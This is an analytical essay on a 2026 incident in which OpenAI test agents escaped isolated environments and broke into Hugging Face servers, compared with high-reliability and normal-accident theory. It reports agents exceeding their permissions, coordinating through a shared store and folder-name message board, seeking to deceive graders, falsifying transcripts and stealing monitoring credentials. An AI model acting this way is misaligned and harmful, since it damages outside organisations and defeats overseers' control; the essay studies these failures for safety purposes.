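In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the environment, the earlier warnings and the company's response. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They say they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not cover the warnings during training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the explanation of why nobody intervened sooner comes mainly from OpenAI.

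The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. The tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent had its own isolated environment with no direct internet connection. Agents obtained software through Artifactory, an internal store that OpenAI used partly to reduce contact with the outside world.

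Agents had begun misusing the store during training in May. One agent left a note there asking for a missing file it needed, and others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store to exchange messages and move through the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

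The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Later that day, one agent started a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. After one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, about 700 joined an attack whose main aim was apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded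 four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off another alert. OpenAI investigated and, on 20 July, connected its agents with the break-in.

| Barrier | What happened | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous requests | OpenAI had switched them off for the test | Absent |
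| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI had concentrated it on other work | Absent |
| Separation between agents | Agents exchanged messages through the shared store | Degraded |
| Block on internet access | It stopped one agent's direct attempt, and the agent then went through the store | Degraded |
| Security alerts | Two came before the attack, but the one that led OpenAI to discover it came six days after it ended | Degraded |
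| Staff on call | They let the test continue on 27 June | Degraded |

Separation and the internet block were not independent, because both failed through the same store. The store also resembles the zirconium liner at Fermi 1, because OpenAI had installed the store partly as a protection and it became part of the accident.

### Why nobody intervened sooner

Different people at OpenAI had seen most of the important signs before the attack, but the company did not put them together. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July or understand why it mattered. The repairs addressed the flaws in the store but not the agents' habit of cooperating through it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

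Hacking also looks normal during a hacking test. On an aircraft carrier, experienced listeners notice a mistake because they know what the correct routine sounds like. Agents searching for security flaws have no such routine, so scanning a network could easily have looked like part of the exercise. This may explain the staff's decision on 27 June, although OpenAI has not said why they made it.

Stopping that test would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents that carried it out started work on or after 8 July. OpenAI would have had to keep similar tests switched off until it understood why agents were communicating. It had a good opportunity to do this after the store crashed, but it restarted the tests three days later.

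### Pauses and disclosures

OpenAI was much more willing to stop work after the attack. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down. Six days later, it found another version of the model and shut that down too. This suggests that even a company determined to stop its models may not know where all of them are running.

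In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and postponed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other tasks waited until engineers moved them to more secure environments, and the company reported "great cost and delays". One of the delayed models was GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

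OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and says the company strengthened its protections accordingly. The pause is evidence that OpenAI would give something up for safety, but the release followed so soon that it is hard to tell how much.

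A second halt followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found access keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. Inc. Russia mentions reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also delayed, but OpenAI did not confirm any connection with the incidents.

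Publishing accident reports is another high reliability practice. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the independent one to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and published the three incidents it found. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed similar escapes and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

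But Hugging Face had already made its break-in public. A better test of openness is whether a company discloses incidents that outsiders have not noticed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses it of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted these incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 of them, about a third, to the public.

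The suit also alleges that agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that became known after July. Prompt notice is especially important in such cases because an agency that does not know about a break-in cannot fix the vulnerability or warn the people whose records it holds. According to Inc. Russia, the state says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and that most of these incidents had not been public before.

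No court has tested the allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had investigated openly and notified the affected organisations. OpenAI also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

### The Berkeley conditions

The comparison below relies mainly on OpenAI, which had the largest known accident and published a detailed account of it. Other developers may be better or worse. The Berkeley group's organisations met some of these conditions because of their technology and others because of how people managed them.

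La Porte and Consolini thought the organisations they studied had nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their work. OpenAI learned only after the attack that its training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind it. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded. Instead, it broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a reward. When OpenAI searched its records after the attack, it also found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on.

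The work on an aircraft carrier changes slowly, whereas OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July and released Astra less than two months later. A new model also changes the hazard, because it may be able to get past barriers that contained its predecessor.

**Long training.** Carrier crews change quickly, but they keep practising tasks the Navy has performed for decades. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authority, so its staff could hardly have rehearsed for it, though they can rehearse for future attacks. The improvements OpenAI announced mainly use AI models to attack its own systems continually, which tests the barriers more than the people who must respond when a barrier fails.

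**Authority to halt work** has changed more than any other condition. In June, the staff on call allowed a suspicious test to continue. OpenAI now lets the people it pages end an experiment, and its 30-minute rule makes a pause the default after the most serious alerts. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove the danger. The rule needs a reliable way to stop the work, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed during the escape of 20 September.

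**Safety above output.** The pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so they are better evidence that it puts safety first than a statement of values would be. But the quick restart on 7 July suggests the opposite. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is trying to win a case, so its account calls for as much caution as the company's.

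OpenAI had several chances to learn from near misses before the attack but learned mainly afterwards. The FAA similarly had records of 85 close encounters before the collision near Washington. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

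Bourrier defined high reliability organisations as ones that society does not allow to fail. AI developers now face lawsuits, subpoenas and demands from lawmakers to slow down, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Inc. Russia, another, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

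OpenAI therefore differed most from the carriers in the conditions that depend on technology. During 2026, it became more like them in some of the conditions that managers control, especially the authority to stop work.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's chart puts research and development firms among systems with complex interactions but loose coupling. Much of an AI developer's work still fits that category, but the risk changes when agents can access other people's systems.

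| Activity | Interactive complexity | Coupling | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | High, because rewards can teach unintended behaviour | Loose while the model stays contained | Lost time and computing; engineers can usually resume from a saved copy |
| Testing agents in isolation | High if the agents share a service | Loose until an agent escapes, then much tighter | Delayed results |
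| Using agents for internal coding and security | High, because they need access to many systems | Moderate | Interrupted work, and weaker protection if the agents provide security |
| Running a public service | High, because customers connect it to their own systems | Moderate to tight | Possible harm to customers who depend on it |

These ratings are judgements, and knowledge of the July attack has influenced them, much as Perrow admitted that accident records might have influenced his own chart.

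The case for high complexity is still strong. OpenAI intended the agents in the July tests to have no contact with one another, but 1,200 agents on one message board form about 719,000 pairs that could interact. Capable agents can also search for connections, whereas the pumps and pipes Perrow described affect one another only by accident. When OpenAI closed one route through the store, the agents found another within about two days.

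Agents may even interfere with the records that people use to understand them. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where agents had made a different command appear in place of the one they had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different records. A misleading light also confused the operators at Three Mile Island, but it was not the result of deliberate interference.

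Coupling was tighter than in an ordinary research firm but looser than in a reactor. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the first command that agents ran on its servers, so people watching the agents would have had time to stop them. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, could boil dry in two or three minutes.

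The events of 19 July show why a quick decision still matters. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine. The first of these actions came more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a rule requiring a pause within 30 minutes could have prevented them all.

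Developers can stop a contained test more easily than operators can shut down a nuclear reactor, which still needs cooling afterward. Stopping becomes harder when customers rely on a model or the company uses it for security. Managers may also hesitate to stop a training run if they expect rivals to continue, although competition does not make the run technically harder to stop.

### Which parts of each theory fit

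OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's account resembles Perrow's idea of a system accident, while California's resembles the management failures that he thought organisations could avoid. Each side has an interest in its own version.

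Much about the accident supports Perrow's theory. A missing file, a shared store and an unsolvable task, each a minor problem alone, combined to help agents form a group that nobody had designed. The accident also began in a safety exercise, one of the tests OpenAI runs to decide what protections a model needs. Staff repaired the fault they could see but missed the interaction that mattered more.

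His theory fits less well with the warnings. An internal team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. As with the memos before Three Mile Island, hindsight makes those warnings look clearer than they were. But loose coupling gave OpenAI time to stop tests in which agents were already escaping, which it could have done without predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

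High reliability theory explains that missed opportunity better. Staff lacked a shared picture of what was happening, and the company had not made clear enough who should stop the work. When another model escaped in September, OpenAI's new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. This is encouraging, though the escape shows that the improved barriers could still fail. It would also be circular to call OpenAI unreliable simply because it had an accident, and reliable whenever it caught one.

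The changes OpenAI made after July draw on both schools. The company removed the store and the shared credential from its research environment, which reduces complexity, as Perrow and Leveson would recommend. It also required stronger sandboxes and two separate layers of network isolation, so that an agent that gets through one layer should still face another. This redundancy directly addresses the July failure, in which a single shared service let agents get around several barriers.

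Perrow's objection applies more to the growing set of systems that monitor and manage those barriers. The stolen credentials for the monitoring tool show that a safeguard can become a target. OpenAI now recommends more controls to protect the existing ones, which leads towards the endless chain of managers that Downer described. Removing an unnecessary connection avoids this problem, so it is often a better first step than adding another monitor.

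Incident counts alone do not show how reliable AI developers are. Anthropic found break-ins in six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500, but OpenAI's 80 incidents are hard to interpret without the number of tests it ran. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that does not look. The figures would be more useful if developers published the number of runs, the share of escapes their own staff caught, and the time between the first alert and the decision to stop.
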